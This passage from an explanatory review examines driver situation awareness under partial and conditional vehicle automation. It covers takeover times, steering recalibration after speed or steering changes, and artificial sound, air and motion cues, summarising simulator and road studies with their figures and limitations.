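Many of these experiments tested people who had used automation for an hour or less, but experience can change how well people use a system and how closely they watch it. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Bears in our midst*, studied the effect of experience on real roads for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Participants drove a Mercedes for an hour with its Level 2 system on or off, and a vehicle with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back overtook them three times.

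Mueller and colleagues studied 31 drivers and found that those unfamiliar with Level 2 automation were less aware of a giant teddy bear when using the system. The system helped only drivers who already knew how to use such systems. Nearly all the experienced users noticed the bear, according to The Drive's *Drivers new to automated assists more often missed a giant teddy bear*, and they were also the most likely to say correctly how many times it had passed.

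Drivers familiar with the system may have more time to look around because they no longer have to work out what it is doing. But the experienced users may have differed in other ways, such as how much they drove. The Mercedes also required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so they could still feel the steering. Spotting a bear requires no knowledge of the car's speed, grip or engine, so the study does not show how much the drivers knew about vehicle state.

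Studies that followed drivers over several weeks found that their attention fell. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes one in which drivers received cars with Volvo's Level 2 system. At first, they showed signs of disengagement about as often with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show these signs when using it as they had been at the start.

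The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) also found that people paid less attention to driving under partial automation after six weeks of getting used to it, at least in simpler surroundings. In a related study of everyday driving, people used Level 2 automation more than 70% of the time, but less often when the driving was demanding. Comparisons of everyday driving with and without automation can mislead, because people may switch it on when the road already requires less attention. The system's warnings became more frequent over the study's six to eight weeks.

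The bear study and the longer studies are compatible, because experience can teach people how to use the time that automation gives them while also making them less inclined to watch the road. Weeks of ordinary use show more of what experienced drivers choose to do than an hour with researchers recording every glance, which shows what they are able to do.

Drivers' own reports of their awareness with automation are mostly favourable. Endsley, the only participant in her own study, reported greater awareness after six months of driving a Tesla Model S. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said they were more aware with Autopilot on because they could look around more. The paper warns that overreliance and fatigue could lower awareness even in people who feel more aware. The Macquarie results give reason to take this warning seriously,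 because participants rated themselves higher but still reacted later.

According to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, eye movements and recognition tests measure attention only indirectly. A driver may look at the road while thinking about something else, or hear a change in tyre noise while looking away.

### Does situation awareness explain anything?

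Some researchers doubt that low awareness can cause poor driving. de Winter and colleagues follow the psychologist John Flach in calling workload and situation awareness "constructs rather than causal agents". On this view, situation awareness is a summary of how people score on certain tests. Saying that drivers braked late because they lacked awareness may only restate that they braked late.

The risk of circular reasoning is greatest when researchers measure awareness by reactions to a hazard, as in several studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed. Researchers who infer low awareness from late braking cannot then use low awareness to explain the late braking. Some findings can also be described without the concept of situation awareness, with little lost. In the Macquarie study, people rated themselves highly and reacted late. In the Brunel simulator, people recalled less when they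 received less feedback.

Those who use the concept can answer that it makes predictions. If awareness is something real that different tests measure, people who score badly on a recall test before a hazard should choose worse actions when the hazard occurs. This prediction isn't circular, because the recall test is separate from the action.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed people short animated clips from a driver's viewpoint, some with a stationary car blocking the lane. Participants decided whether and how to take over, then recreated the scene in a top-down view to show what they had taken in. Measures of their awareness had only low to moderate correlations with the accuracy of their decisions.

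If the correlation between situation awareness and decision quality were 0.3, drivers whose awareness was one standard deviation below the mean would, on average, make decisions only 0.3 standard deviations worse than the mean. Drivers can make good decisions without being aware of everything around them. For example, a driver who sees a stationary car ahead may know to brake without remembering how fast the traffic behind was moving.

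Weak correlations can also come from imprecise tests. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, from 0 to 1. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Lu and colleagues' result means that a person's awareness score is a poor guide to what that person will do, but it does not show that awareness is unimportant.

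Lacuna Agency's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, published by the UK government in January 2025, describes a simulator project on people who must be ready to take over from a self-driving car. One aim was to find thresholds of situation awareness that would ensure a safe return to manual driving. If awareness scores predict performance only weakly, some people who meet any given threshold will still drive badly, and some who fall short of it would have driven well.

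## Taking back control after automation

Drivers can react quickly to a takeover request and still steer badly. Most researchers have timed the first reaction, so there is much less evidence about how well drivers control the car over the next few seconds, when having lost their feel for it would matter most.

### From looking up to stable control

Suppose a car sounds a takeover request at 70 mph while its driver is reading messages. The driver then goes through four stages, which can overlap:

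1. **Looking up.** The driver hears the request, looks at the road and starts to work out what is happening.
2. **Hands on the wheel.** The driver puts down the phone, takes hold of the steering wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
3. **First input.** The driver steers, brakes or presses a button, and the automation switches off. The time from the request to this point is usually called the takeover time.
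4. **Stable control.** The driver settles the car on a suitable path at a suitable speed and no longer needs large corrections.

Taking hold of the wheel requires little thought. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings took hold of it sooner. But greater awareness did not always shorten the takeover time, especially in complex situations. It also did not reliably improve driving after the takeover, as measured by harsh acceleration, how close the car came to a collision and how far it strayed. The paper cites a study in which awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on such measures, while stress made them worse.

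Mole and colleagues argue in their review that good steering after a takeover depends on perceptual-motor calibration and on coordinating gaze with steering, neither of which reaction times capture. Calibration is the learned match between what drivers perceive and how much they steer or brake. Gaze coordination matters because a driver who has just looked up from a phone has to find the stretch of road one or two seconds ahead before using it to steer.

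A driver can grab the wheel and turn it within a second, before knowing where to go or how strongly the car will respond. The takeover time would be excellent, but the driver might then need several large steering corrections.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest comparison of takeover times, pooled 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 85 m. The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. People took 0.87 seconds when they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

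Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what makes people faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
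| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the collision or other limit that the car is approaching. Drivers with a longer budget take over later, probably because they don't need to hurry, since extra time does not make them less able to respond. Takeover times therefore depend on when drivers choose to respond as well as how quickly they can, and a long one may mean only that the driver looked around carefully first.

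The average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take. Times varied much more between people in conditions with longer average times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. Martens and Zhang, two members of the same team, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that their analysis did not measure the quality of the takeover. Wang and Zhou, in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), cite a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

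Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. More realistic simulators did not produce significantly different average takeover times, but motion may still matter, because the measurement stopped before the driver had to control the car for long.

A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It reports 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. The drivers were probably test drivers employed to watch the road, in which case these times do not show how quickly someone reading messages would respond.

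### The seconds after a takeover on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The recording software either drove the car or logged what the manufacturer's system did. They analysed 6,206 cases in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. The systems were Level 2, so drivers often took over without being asked.

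Among drivers who braked or steered, 65.6% began before the automation switched off, though usually by only a fraction of a second. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to contact fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to contact was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about a quarter of the cases where the car was closing at switch-off, it was still closing five seconds later and the time to contact had not returned to its earlier level.

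As the earlier rule about tau implies, time to contact can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c* and braking reduces the closing speed at a rate *b*, the time to contact changes by −1 + *s*·*b*/*c*² seconds per second. With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the time to contact is 3.75 seconds. Steady braking at 1.1 m/s² would just prevent a collision, but the time to contact starts rising immediately only if the driver brakes harder than 2.1 m/s².

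The study also has no comparison group of people who drove by hand throughout. Drivers take over when a situation is getting worse, so it would often have kept getting worse for a moment whoever was in control. Still, the data show that switching off the automation is a poor marker of the end of a takeover.

Wang and Zhou also found signs that drivers still respond to looming, the growth of the image of the vehicle ahead, when they are supervising the car rather than controlling it. They modelled how drivers braked after takeovers, then applied the model to the automated driving beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over if the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than it would have under the modelled braking. However, including this difference barely improved predictions of when drivers would take over, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance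 and 1 is perfect.

### The same turn of the wheel at a higher speed

A driver who gives up control at 30 mph and takes it back at 45 mph returns to a car that responds differently to the steering wheel. In steady cornering, the sideways acceleration is:

*a* = δ·*v*² / (*L* + *K*·*v*²)

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. *K* describes understeer, the extra steering that a car needs as it corners harder. A typical car might have *L* = 2.7 m, *K* = 0.0024 radians per m/s² and a steering ratio of 15, so turning the steering wheel 10° turns the front wheels 0.67°, or 0.0116 radians.

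At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), *v*² is 180 and the denominator is 2.7 + 0.43 = 3.13. The car accelerates sideways at 57.4 m/s² per radian, which gives 0.67 m/s² for this small angle. The table gives the results for other speeds. The figures in the last column slightly overstate the movement because they ignore the time the sideways acceleration takes to build up.

| Speed | Sideways acceleration from a 10° turn | Sideways movement after one second |
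|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.19 m/s² | 0.09 m |
| 30 mph | 0.67 m/s² | 0.33 m |
| 45 mph | 1.28 m/s² | 0.64 m |
| 70 mph | 2.26 m/s² | 1.13 m |

A steering correction that suited 30 mph therefore moves the car almost twice as far sideways at 45 mph. To get the same sideways acceleration as at 30 mph, the driver would have to turn the wheel only 5.2°.

Drivers cannot halve all their steering movements, though. Following a bend with a radius of 300 m takes about 9° of steering at 30 mph and 10.5° at 45 mph, because understeer makes the car run slightly wide. Only quick corrections within the bend need much less steering at the higher speed. People who drive by hand learn these adjustments as the speed changes, usually without being able to describe them.

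The error is small in ordinary lane keeping but could be serious in an emergency. Turning the wheel 60° at 30 mph gives about 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At 45 mph the formula gives 7.7 m/s², which is close to the limit of grip on a dry road and probably beyond it on a wet one.

### When the steering has changed

*Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) tested how drivers cope when a car's steering has changed since they last steered it. R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016) reports that 22 people drove an experimental car on a track in runs of about 15 seconds. Each run consisted of a straight and a lane change, after which the driver let go of the wheel and the car steered itself back to the start. Drivers did four normal runs, ten with altered steering and six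 with the normal steering restored.

For some drivers, the experimenters changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1. Turning the front wheels by 6° then took 12° of steering wheel rotation instead of 90°. The experimenters told drivers about the change in advance and let them try out the steering on the straight.

According to Popular Science's *New study*, however, these drivers swung the wheel back and forth more often and overshot the first large manoeuvre. Their steering improved with practice, but when the normal steering ratio returned, they turned the wheel too little and had to adjust again. None of these errors made anyone miss the lane change.

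Knowing about the change evidently did not replace practice. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, attributes this to the difference between explicit and implicit learning, because drivers can understand that the steering is more sensitive before their movements adjust to it. A dashboard message that speed has increased might therefore make drivers more careful without making their steering accurate.

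In *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) estimate that the adjustment took one to two minutes, which would be four to eight runs. But in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, a thesis on the same line of experiments, Russell (2015) refers to several seconds. Drivers may have corrected the worst errors within seconds and made smaller improvements over later runs.

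The change in steering was also extreme, making the car turn 7.5 times as fast for a given movement of the wheel. Russell compares this to going from about 9 to 67 mph in a car with no understeer. The example car above does understeer, so the same increase in speed would make it turn only about 4.2 times as fast, and going from 30 to 45 mph would make it turn 28% faster. Sideways acceleration would rise by more, but the experiment still tested a much larger change than most takeovers would involve.

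The drivers made errors because the steering had changed. Automation alone did not cause the errors, because the car also drove itself back to the start between the normal runs. Automation matters because it lets the steering change while nobody is steering, so the driver meets the change all at once. The drivers also had no sensory warning, because cruise control held the speed constant. The road did not flow past faster and the wind did not get louder when the steering became more sensitive.

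Other drivers, whose steering torque was changed to make the wheel heavier or lighter, needed no time to adjust. Russell concludes that drivers adapt their steering to the angle of the wheel rather than its torque. On this evidence, a steer-by-wire car with an unfamiliar steering weight should cause less trouble at a takeover than one with an unfamiliar ratio, although drivers could still miss torque as a cue to grip. In another of Russell's experiments, the car imitated driving on ice, and how much drivers had to adapt depended on their driving style.

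### When the speed seems to change

In most real takeovers, the speed changes but the steering ratio does not, so a driver who is watching can see the change. Mole and colleagues tested whether seeing the change is enough for drivers to recalibrate their steering. Their method relied on the earlier finding that people steer too far into a bend when the ground flows past too fast, and not far enough when it flows too slowly.

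Twenty people sat in a fixed seat in front of a large screen and travelled round bends with a 60 m radius at a simulated 30 mph. The automation drove for 10 to 12 seconds and let the car drift 1.25 m towards the outside of the bend. A tone signalled that they should take hold of the wheel, and they got control at a second tone two seconds later. They then had ten seconds to bring the car back to the middle of the road.

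The experimenters made the ground flow 50% faster or slower than the true speed, while the edges of the road moved correctly. They altered the flow during the automated period, the manual period or both. The table shows how much closer to the inside of the bend people drove with fast flow than with slow flow.

| When the flow was altered | Difference in road position (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Manual driving only | 0.026 to 0.166 m |
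| Automated and manual driving | 0.035 to 0.18 m |
| Automated driving only | −0.075 to 0.022 m |

Altered flow biased people's steering when they saw it while steering, but there was no clear bias if they had seen it only while the car drove itself.

Mole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people did not recalibrate while the automation was driving. They were still set for the normal flow when it returned, so they made no errors. This would be a problem on a real road, because if the car really had sped up from 30 to 45 mph, the driver would take over with steering suited to 30.

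Alternatively, people may have adjusted to the altered flow during automation, then readjusted almost instantly when it returned to normal. This would be reassuring, because drivers could then adjust just as quickly after a real change in speed. Mole and colleagues consider this less likely, because in earlier experiments the errors caused by altered flow took a few seconds to develop.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the errors were in the car's position on the road, which takes time to change even if the driver's steering changes at once. An extra sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s² moves a car only 5 cm after one second and 45 cm after three. Steering-wheel movement in the first few tenths of a second would distinguish the explanations better than the car's average position over ten seconds.

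People who saw altered flow both during automation and while steering were biased about as much as those who saw it only while steering, so the earlier exposure seems to have added little. This could mean that people learned nothing during automation, or that they adjusted very quickly whenever the flow changed.

People in this experiment also had only the picture, with no motion or cabin sound. In a real car that sped up from 30 to 45 mph in one gear, the pitch of the engine would rise by half. On a bend with a radius of 60 m, the sideways acceleration would more than double, from 3.0 to 6.7 m/s². The experiment cannot show whether people would recalibrate during automation if they could also hear and feel the car. Ten seconds of automation may also be too short for learning that would happen over a longer drive.

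### Hiding the road and feeling the bend

Drivers who have not been watching the road have a more obvious disadvantage. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters by hiding the road to different degrees. Seventy-five drivers, in five groups of 15, used a moving-base simulator containing a full car. The automation drove at 70 mph on a motorway. For 100 seconds before each event, the screens showed the normal view, a partly see-through grey filter, or a filter that hid the road completely. Some drivers also had a task to do.

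The view then returned to normal and a symbol warned drivers that the automation was uncertain. Drivers had to decide whether to take over. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later. A driver who did nothing would hit it after another three seconds. The table gives average times from the moment the view returned. "Start of avoidance" is when the driver began to steer or brake to avoid a crash. It excludes earlier touches of the wheel or brake pedal, which many drivers made without trying to avoid anything.

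| View and task during automation | Takeover time | Start of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view, repeating numbers aloud | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Partly hidden view | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Hidden view, quiz on the screen | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Hidden view | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Drivers with a clear view took over up to 0.8 seconds sooner, but they did not start to avoid the car ahead significantly sooner. On average, they waited 1.25 seconds between taking over and acting, while drivers with a fully hidden view and no task waited 0.57 seconds. The groups also did not differ in whether they crashed. Measuring only takeover time would have missed that taking over sooner made no detectable difference to the outcome.

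The urgency of the situation when drivers acted was more informative. Every driver who crashed began to respond when the time to contact was already less than about 3.3 seconds, and braked without steering. All the crashes happened in the first of the two braking events, so experiencing the hazard once may have been enough to help.

This does not show that looking away is harmless. Drivers had three seconds to look at the road before the car ahead braked, and earlier work by the same team found that differences in where people looked disappeared within two seconds. With less time, the hidden view might have mattered more. The groups were also small, and their average ages ranged from 29 to 39.

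Louw and colleagues excluded 26 of the 150 cases because they could not analyse the steering in the usual way. In 11 of these, drivers braked so hard that they skidded and steering had no effect. The excluded cases may have been some of the worst-controlled takeovers. The study also did not test calibration to a new speed, because drivers drove by hand at about 70 mph and then switched on the automation at the same speed.

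*Feel the Movement* (Borojeni, Boll and colleagues, 2018) studied how motion affects responses to takeover requests, using a simulator in which drivers could feel the car's motion even when they could not see the road. Previous work, often in simulators that stayed still, had found that people respond quickly to urgent signals. In the moving simulator, this was true only on straight roads. On curves, people responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones.

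Drivers who feel the car cornering may respond more slowly because they know a sudden movement of the wheel could be dangerous, so they check the road first. They may also find an alarming signal harder to deal with when their bodies are already being pushed sideways. The delay would be sensible in the first case but a problem in the second, and reaction times alone are not enough to distinguish them. Either way, takeover times from a stationary simulator may not apply to bends.

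### Lost calibration, distraction, short warnings and sleepiness

To measure how much of the trouble comes from lost calibration, an experiment has to separate it from the effects of looking away. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) came closest to doing this in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*. Using a moving-base simulator at BMW, they varied where people looked and how recently they had driven by hand.

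During a 13-minute drive at 130 km/h, 88 people did a visual task either on the windscreen, close to the view of the road, or on a tablet near the gear lever. Half of them also had to take over four times along the way and drive for 30 seconds each time. The others did not drive by hand until the end. Everyone then had to take over in a bend with two crashed cars 4.8 seconds ahead.

Looking near the road made people put their hands on the wheel sooner, but recent driving did not significantly affect this. Looking near the road and recent driving both made people switch off the automation sooner and steer more steadily afterwards. Their effects on steering were about equal. Each accounted for roughly 5% of the variation between people that the other factor did not explain, so most of the variation came from something else.

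The combined difference was larger. People who had both looked near the road and driven recently switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than those who had done neither. A car travels about 20 m in that time at that speed. The variation in their steering angle was also 37% lower.

In Dillmann and colleagues' study, the four earlier takeovers also gave people practice at taking over, so the effect of recent driving may not be an effect of calibration. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people took over one second faster the second time than the first. Driving for 30 seconds at a time may also have kept people more alert. The car's speed and steering did not change during the drive, so there was nothing new to calibrate to. The study therefore supports giving drivers regular practice more firmly than it supports any explanation of why practice helps. Dillmann and colleagues also had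 to exclude 52 of the 140 people they recruited, mostly because of software errors.

Distraction and the length of the warning are the best-supported causes of a slow first input. Holding a device adds more than a second on average, while a visual task that leaves the hands free adds only 0.3 seconds, so much of the delay probably comes from having to put the device down. Nothing in these studies suggests that lost calibration makes drivers slower to look up or take hold of the wheel.

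Short warnings cause a different problem. Louw and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers given less time reacted faster but then braked or swerved harder. They argue that this is an appropriate response to a more urgent situation rather than a loss of skill. According to reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and ten is adequate. Dillmann and colleagues deliberately allowed less than five seconds, and eight of their 88 drivers crashed, with the crashes spread about evenly across the groups.

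Lost calibration probably matters most in the first seconds of steering if the car or road has changed a lot since the driver last had control. A driver who takes over at the same speed on the same dry motorway should have little to relearn, unlike one who takes over at a higher speed after rain. No experiment has yet measured this effect in a real car with a realistic change of speed.

Sleepiness is the hardest of these causes to assess. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that long periods of automated driving make people sleepier and less ready to take over. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because many studies did not record it. The delay of 1.19 seconds for people with closed eyes comes from five studies at most, and someone who has closed their eyes for an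 experiment may be wide awake. A driver who has fallen asleep could take much longer to respond.

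## Putting the cues back with sound, vibration and motion

Designers can try to replace lost cues with artificial ones. Some are warnings, such as the chime of a takeover request, which sounds once when the driver needs to act. Others run continuously and change with what the car is doing, as engine noise does in a petrol car. A car can also signal routine manoeuvres, for example by leaning slightly before it changes lane.

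How well an artificial cue works depends on how the driver lost the original. If an electric car has no engine note, loudspeakers can supply one. Sound or vibration can still reach a driver who is reading instead of watching the road. Decoupling is harder to undo, because no signal can make the driver the cause of the car's movements, but an announcement just before a lane change can prepare the driver for the movement. When the automation cancels a disturbance, the only sign of it is how hard the system is working, so the car would have to convey that effort, perhaps with a tone that rises as the car steers harder against a crosswind.

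A cue can make people like or trust a car more without giving them any useful information about it, so what each experiment measured matters a great deal.

### Driving sounds for a car that drives itself

In *What's Around the Corner?* (2014), Beattie, Baillie and colleagues tested whether the direction of a sound could show what an automated car was about to do. To choose the sounds, they first rode with eight drivers, who lifted a finger from the steering wheel whenever they noticed a sound. The researchers then recorded the sounds of acceleration, braking, gear changes and indicators in real cars.

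Fifteen people heard these sounds through headphones. In half the trials they drove a simulated car through city streets, and in the other half they watched two-minute videos of the same streets, as if the car were driving itself. The table shows their average answers to two questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, across both kinds of trial.

| Sounds | Did the sound make you more aware of the car's actions? | Did its position alert you to what the car intended? |
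|---|---|---|
| From their usual places in a car | 3.43 | 3.00 |
| From places that drivers had chosen | 3.30 | 2.83 |
| Indicator from the side of the turn | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| The same, with the acceleration sound moving towards the driver | 4.13 | 3.37 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.47 |

On the second question, an indicator sound from the side of the turn scored significantly higher than sounds from the usual places or from places the drivers had chosen. The comparison with silence means little. Everyone gave silence the lowest mark on the first question, but that was the only sensible answer when there was no sound to make them more aware.

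Participants felt much less in control when watching the videos (1.91) than when driving (3.47), and Beattie and colleagues found no clear evidence that sounds from different directions restored the feeling. Participants never had to take over from the car. They were also not asked what it was about to do, so the ratings measure confidence rather than knowledge.

*A Comparison of Artificial Driving Sounds for Automated Vehicles* (Beattie, Baillie and Halvey, 2015) then compared four ways of conveying the same actions. Fourteen people heard abstract tones, short sound clips, a spoken commentary or recordings of a Volkswagen Polo. The main tone rose in pitch with engine speed. The clips included revving for acceleration and a tyre screech for braking, and the voice said phrases such as "accelerating". The clips and the voice repeated every two seconds while the car sped up or slowed down. The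 table gives the results for automated driving, in which participants again watched videos.

| Sound | Workload (out of 30, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded car | 10.7 | 84.5 |
| Abstract tones | 14.0 | 65.4 |
| Speech | 20.8 | 48.9 |
| Short clips | 22.6 | 32.7 |

The abstract tones did not differ significantly from the recorded car sound in workload or usability, though a test with 14 people could miss a real difference. In a second experiment with 14 other people, tones that changed in pitch did about as well as real car sounds, but tones that repeated faster as the engine sped up did worse. No artificial sound did better than real car sounds in either experiment. Neither experiment included silence, so the results don't show whether any of the sounds helped.

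In the second experiment, people most often described the acceleration tones as satisfying when they drove by hand and annoying when the car drove itself. Drivers may welcome a rising tone because it confirms that pressing the pedal has worked, but hear it as mere noise if they haven't pressed anything. But people watching a video also had little to do except listen, which could make any tone more irritating.

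### Continuous sound on a real road

Bazilinskyy (2018), in *Auditory feedback for automated driving*, tested continuous sounds with 23 licensed truck drivers on a motorway near Gothenburg. The truck had adaptive cruise control, and the drivers steered it themselves. Three sounds blended with the noise already in the cabin:

- **Cruise control:** a hiss like wind played whenever the system was on and rose in pitch with speed. At 80 km/h it centred on about 3,500 Hz.
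- **Lane position:** a tone grew louder on the side towards which the truck was drifting.
- **Following distance:** another wind-like hiss began when the truck was less than 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, or 78 m at 80 km/h, and grew louder as the gap shrank.

The drivers understood the sounds but generally did not like them. On a scale from −2 to +2, average satisfaction was −0.76 for the cruise control sound, −0.28 for lane position, −0.08 for following distance and −0.49 for all three together. Usefulness ratings were close to zero. One driver compared the cruise control sound to a "malfunctioning fan", and several could not tell the sounds apart when they played together. Some drivers liked the lane sound, including one who preferred it to the standard lane warning because it felt supportive rather than critical.

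Bazilinskyy suggests that truck drivers dislike extra noise because they spend so long in their cabins. That may be true of professional drivers, but these participants worked for Volvo Trucks, and 13 of them had driven a truck no more than 1,000 km in the past year. People who drive all day might object more strongly or get used to the sounds. The results are all opinions, so a sound that drivers disliked could still have improved their lane keeping or following distance.

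Several drivers said they would rather have silence when cruise control was on and a sound when it was off. This would be more pleasant, but more dangerous if the driver missed the sound or the loudspeaker broke, because the driver would think the truck was controlling its speed when it was not. If the sound instead meant that cruise control was on, the same failures would only lead the driver to take over unnecessarily.

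Sounds that imitate wind could also mislead drivers. People judge speed partly by the loudness of wind noise, so a truck that gets closer to the vehicle ahead at a constant speed would sound as if it were speeding up. The driver might slow down in response, which would help in that moment, but wind noise would become a less reliable guide to speed.

Sound can carry a lot of information if drivers have time to learn it. In three of Bazilinskyy's simulator experiments, blindfolded people steered by sound around a track with right-angled corners while the car controlled its own speed. The sound indicated when they were more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. A driver with a lot of practice and a good knowledge of the system could stay on the road for five minutes.

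This worked only if the sound reflected where the car would be about two seconds later. A signal based on the car's current position came too late for corners. Sighted drivers also look one to two seconds ahead, so the finding probably applies to other artificial steering cues. Extra sounds increased the workload without improving steering.

### Air and surround sound for a driver who is typing

*Leveraging peripheral interactions to improve drivers' situation awareness and NDRT efficiency* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of Level 3 automation, reports the largest gains in measured awareness. Participants typed out a novel on a laptop while the car drove through city traffic. Loudspeakers around them played footsteps for pedestrians, bells for bicycles and motor sounds for vehicles. Each sound came from the direction of the road user and was louder at close range. Nozzles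 blew puffs of air at about 4 m/s to signal the car's next manoeuvre. Air from the front meant braking, and air from behind on one side meant a move to that side.

Both cues pulsed faster as the risk rose. They began at one pulse per second when a collision was ten seconds away at current speeds, and the rate doubled at six seconds and again at three.

Participants answered recall questions during four pauses in each drive. In the first experiment, with 21 people, air raised correct answers about the car's behaviour from 51% to 94%. Sound raised correct answers about other road users from 61% to 91%, and air raised them to 76%, even though it gave no direct information about other road users. Participants said that when they felt the car was about to brake or turn, they could often guess why.

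In a second experiment, 30 people typed easy or difficult text. With both cues, the overall score rose from 65% to 88% during easy typing and from 52% to 84% during difficult typing. Average trust also rose, from 4.38 to 5.32 out of 7.

The questions closely matched the information in the cues, which probably made the gains larger. Participants had to identify the type, direction and risk level of each road user, and the car's planned response. Before the drives, they had learned the code and scored at least 90% on a test. Someone who remembered four quick puffs from the front could therefore answer two questions correctly without understanding the traffic.

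The simulator also stayed still. In a real car, drivers would feel braking and sideways movement, so even without puffs of air they might answer more than 51% of the questions about the car's behaviour correctly. The air was partly replacing motion cues that the simulator lacked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the missing motion is an important cue, and suggest that the air would work better as an early signal that real motion then confirms.

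Other sounds could mask the artificial ones on a real road. In the simulator, the cues reached about 60 decibels and the background noise was about 40. At 100 km/h, the electric car that Li and colleagues recorded was almost as loud as the cues, and the diesel they recorded was louder than the cues. Louder cues would be easier to hear but could mask a siren or a change in tyre noise. Open windows and air conditioning could interfere with the puffs of air.

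The air cue for braking also contradicts experience. It blows air from the front, but someone in an open car feels less wind from the front when slowing down. Zhu and colleagues chose the front because people were less sensitive to air from behind, and found that participants could recognise the signal after brief training. Participants might not, however, interpret it correctly in an emergency after weeks without practice.

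A more serious problem is that the artificial cues and the automation would depend on the same sensors. In the simulation, the computer knew where every pedestrian was. If a real car fails to detect a pedestrian, it will neither brake nor play footsteps. That is when the driver most needs to step in, but the silence will suggest that the road is clear.

People may rely on that silence. With both cues, participants in the first experiment typed 46% faster, and 19 of the 21 said artificial cues let them concentrate more deeply on typing. This is a benefit if the cues are reliable, but it suggests people checked the road less. Zhu and colleagues did not measure takeovers, so it is unclear whether better answers would lead to better driving. Each person drove for about 70 minutes in total, too little to show whether they would eventually ignore the cues or find them annoying.

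### Pitching and rolling the car's body

A car can also signal through its own movement. In *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Wald (2024) used an Audi A5 with motors that could raise or lower the suspension at each wheel. The car pitched by 1° when it detected a slower vehicle ahead, or by 2° if the situation was critical. About two seconds before starting a lane change, it rolled by 3° towards the new lane.

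The driver feels the tilt as acceleration, as in a tilting simulator cabin. A 1° pitch feels like about 0.17 m/s² and a 3° roll like about 0.51 m/s². The roll pulls the driver towards the new lane, whereas the start of the lane change pushes the driver away from it. The signal should therefore be easy to tell apart from the manoeuvre, although drivers may have to learn what it means.

In the first of Wald's motorway experiments, 60 people each drove with and without the added motion. Both versions had a display showing what the car was doing, and the indicator clicked during automatic lane changes. In one group of 20, the car controlled only its speed. In another, it also steered while the driver supervised, and in the third the driver watched videos. The motion did not significantly increase trust in the automation or awareness of who was responsible for what. People found the car slightly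 less comfortable with the added motion.

The supervising drivers liked the motion least. They rated the version with motion 4.40 out of 7 for likeability and the version without it 6.00. These drivers also had the most experience with adaptive cruise control, and across the whole sample, people with more experience tended to like the motion less. They may have felt they already understood the car well enough.

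Wald had told these participants about the motion beforehand, but the 47 people in the second experiment did not know about it. They switched from manual driving to partial automation, then to a higher level at which they could do a puzzle, and back again. The table compares their results with and without the motion.

| Measure | Without added motion | With added motion | Statistically significant? |
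|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.09 | No |
| Predictability of the car (15-point scale) | 11.21 | 11.57 | Yes |
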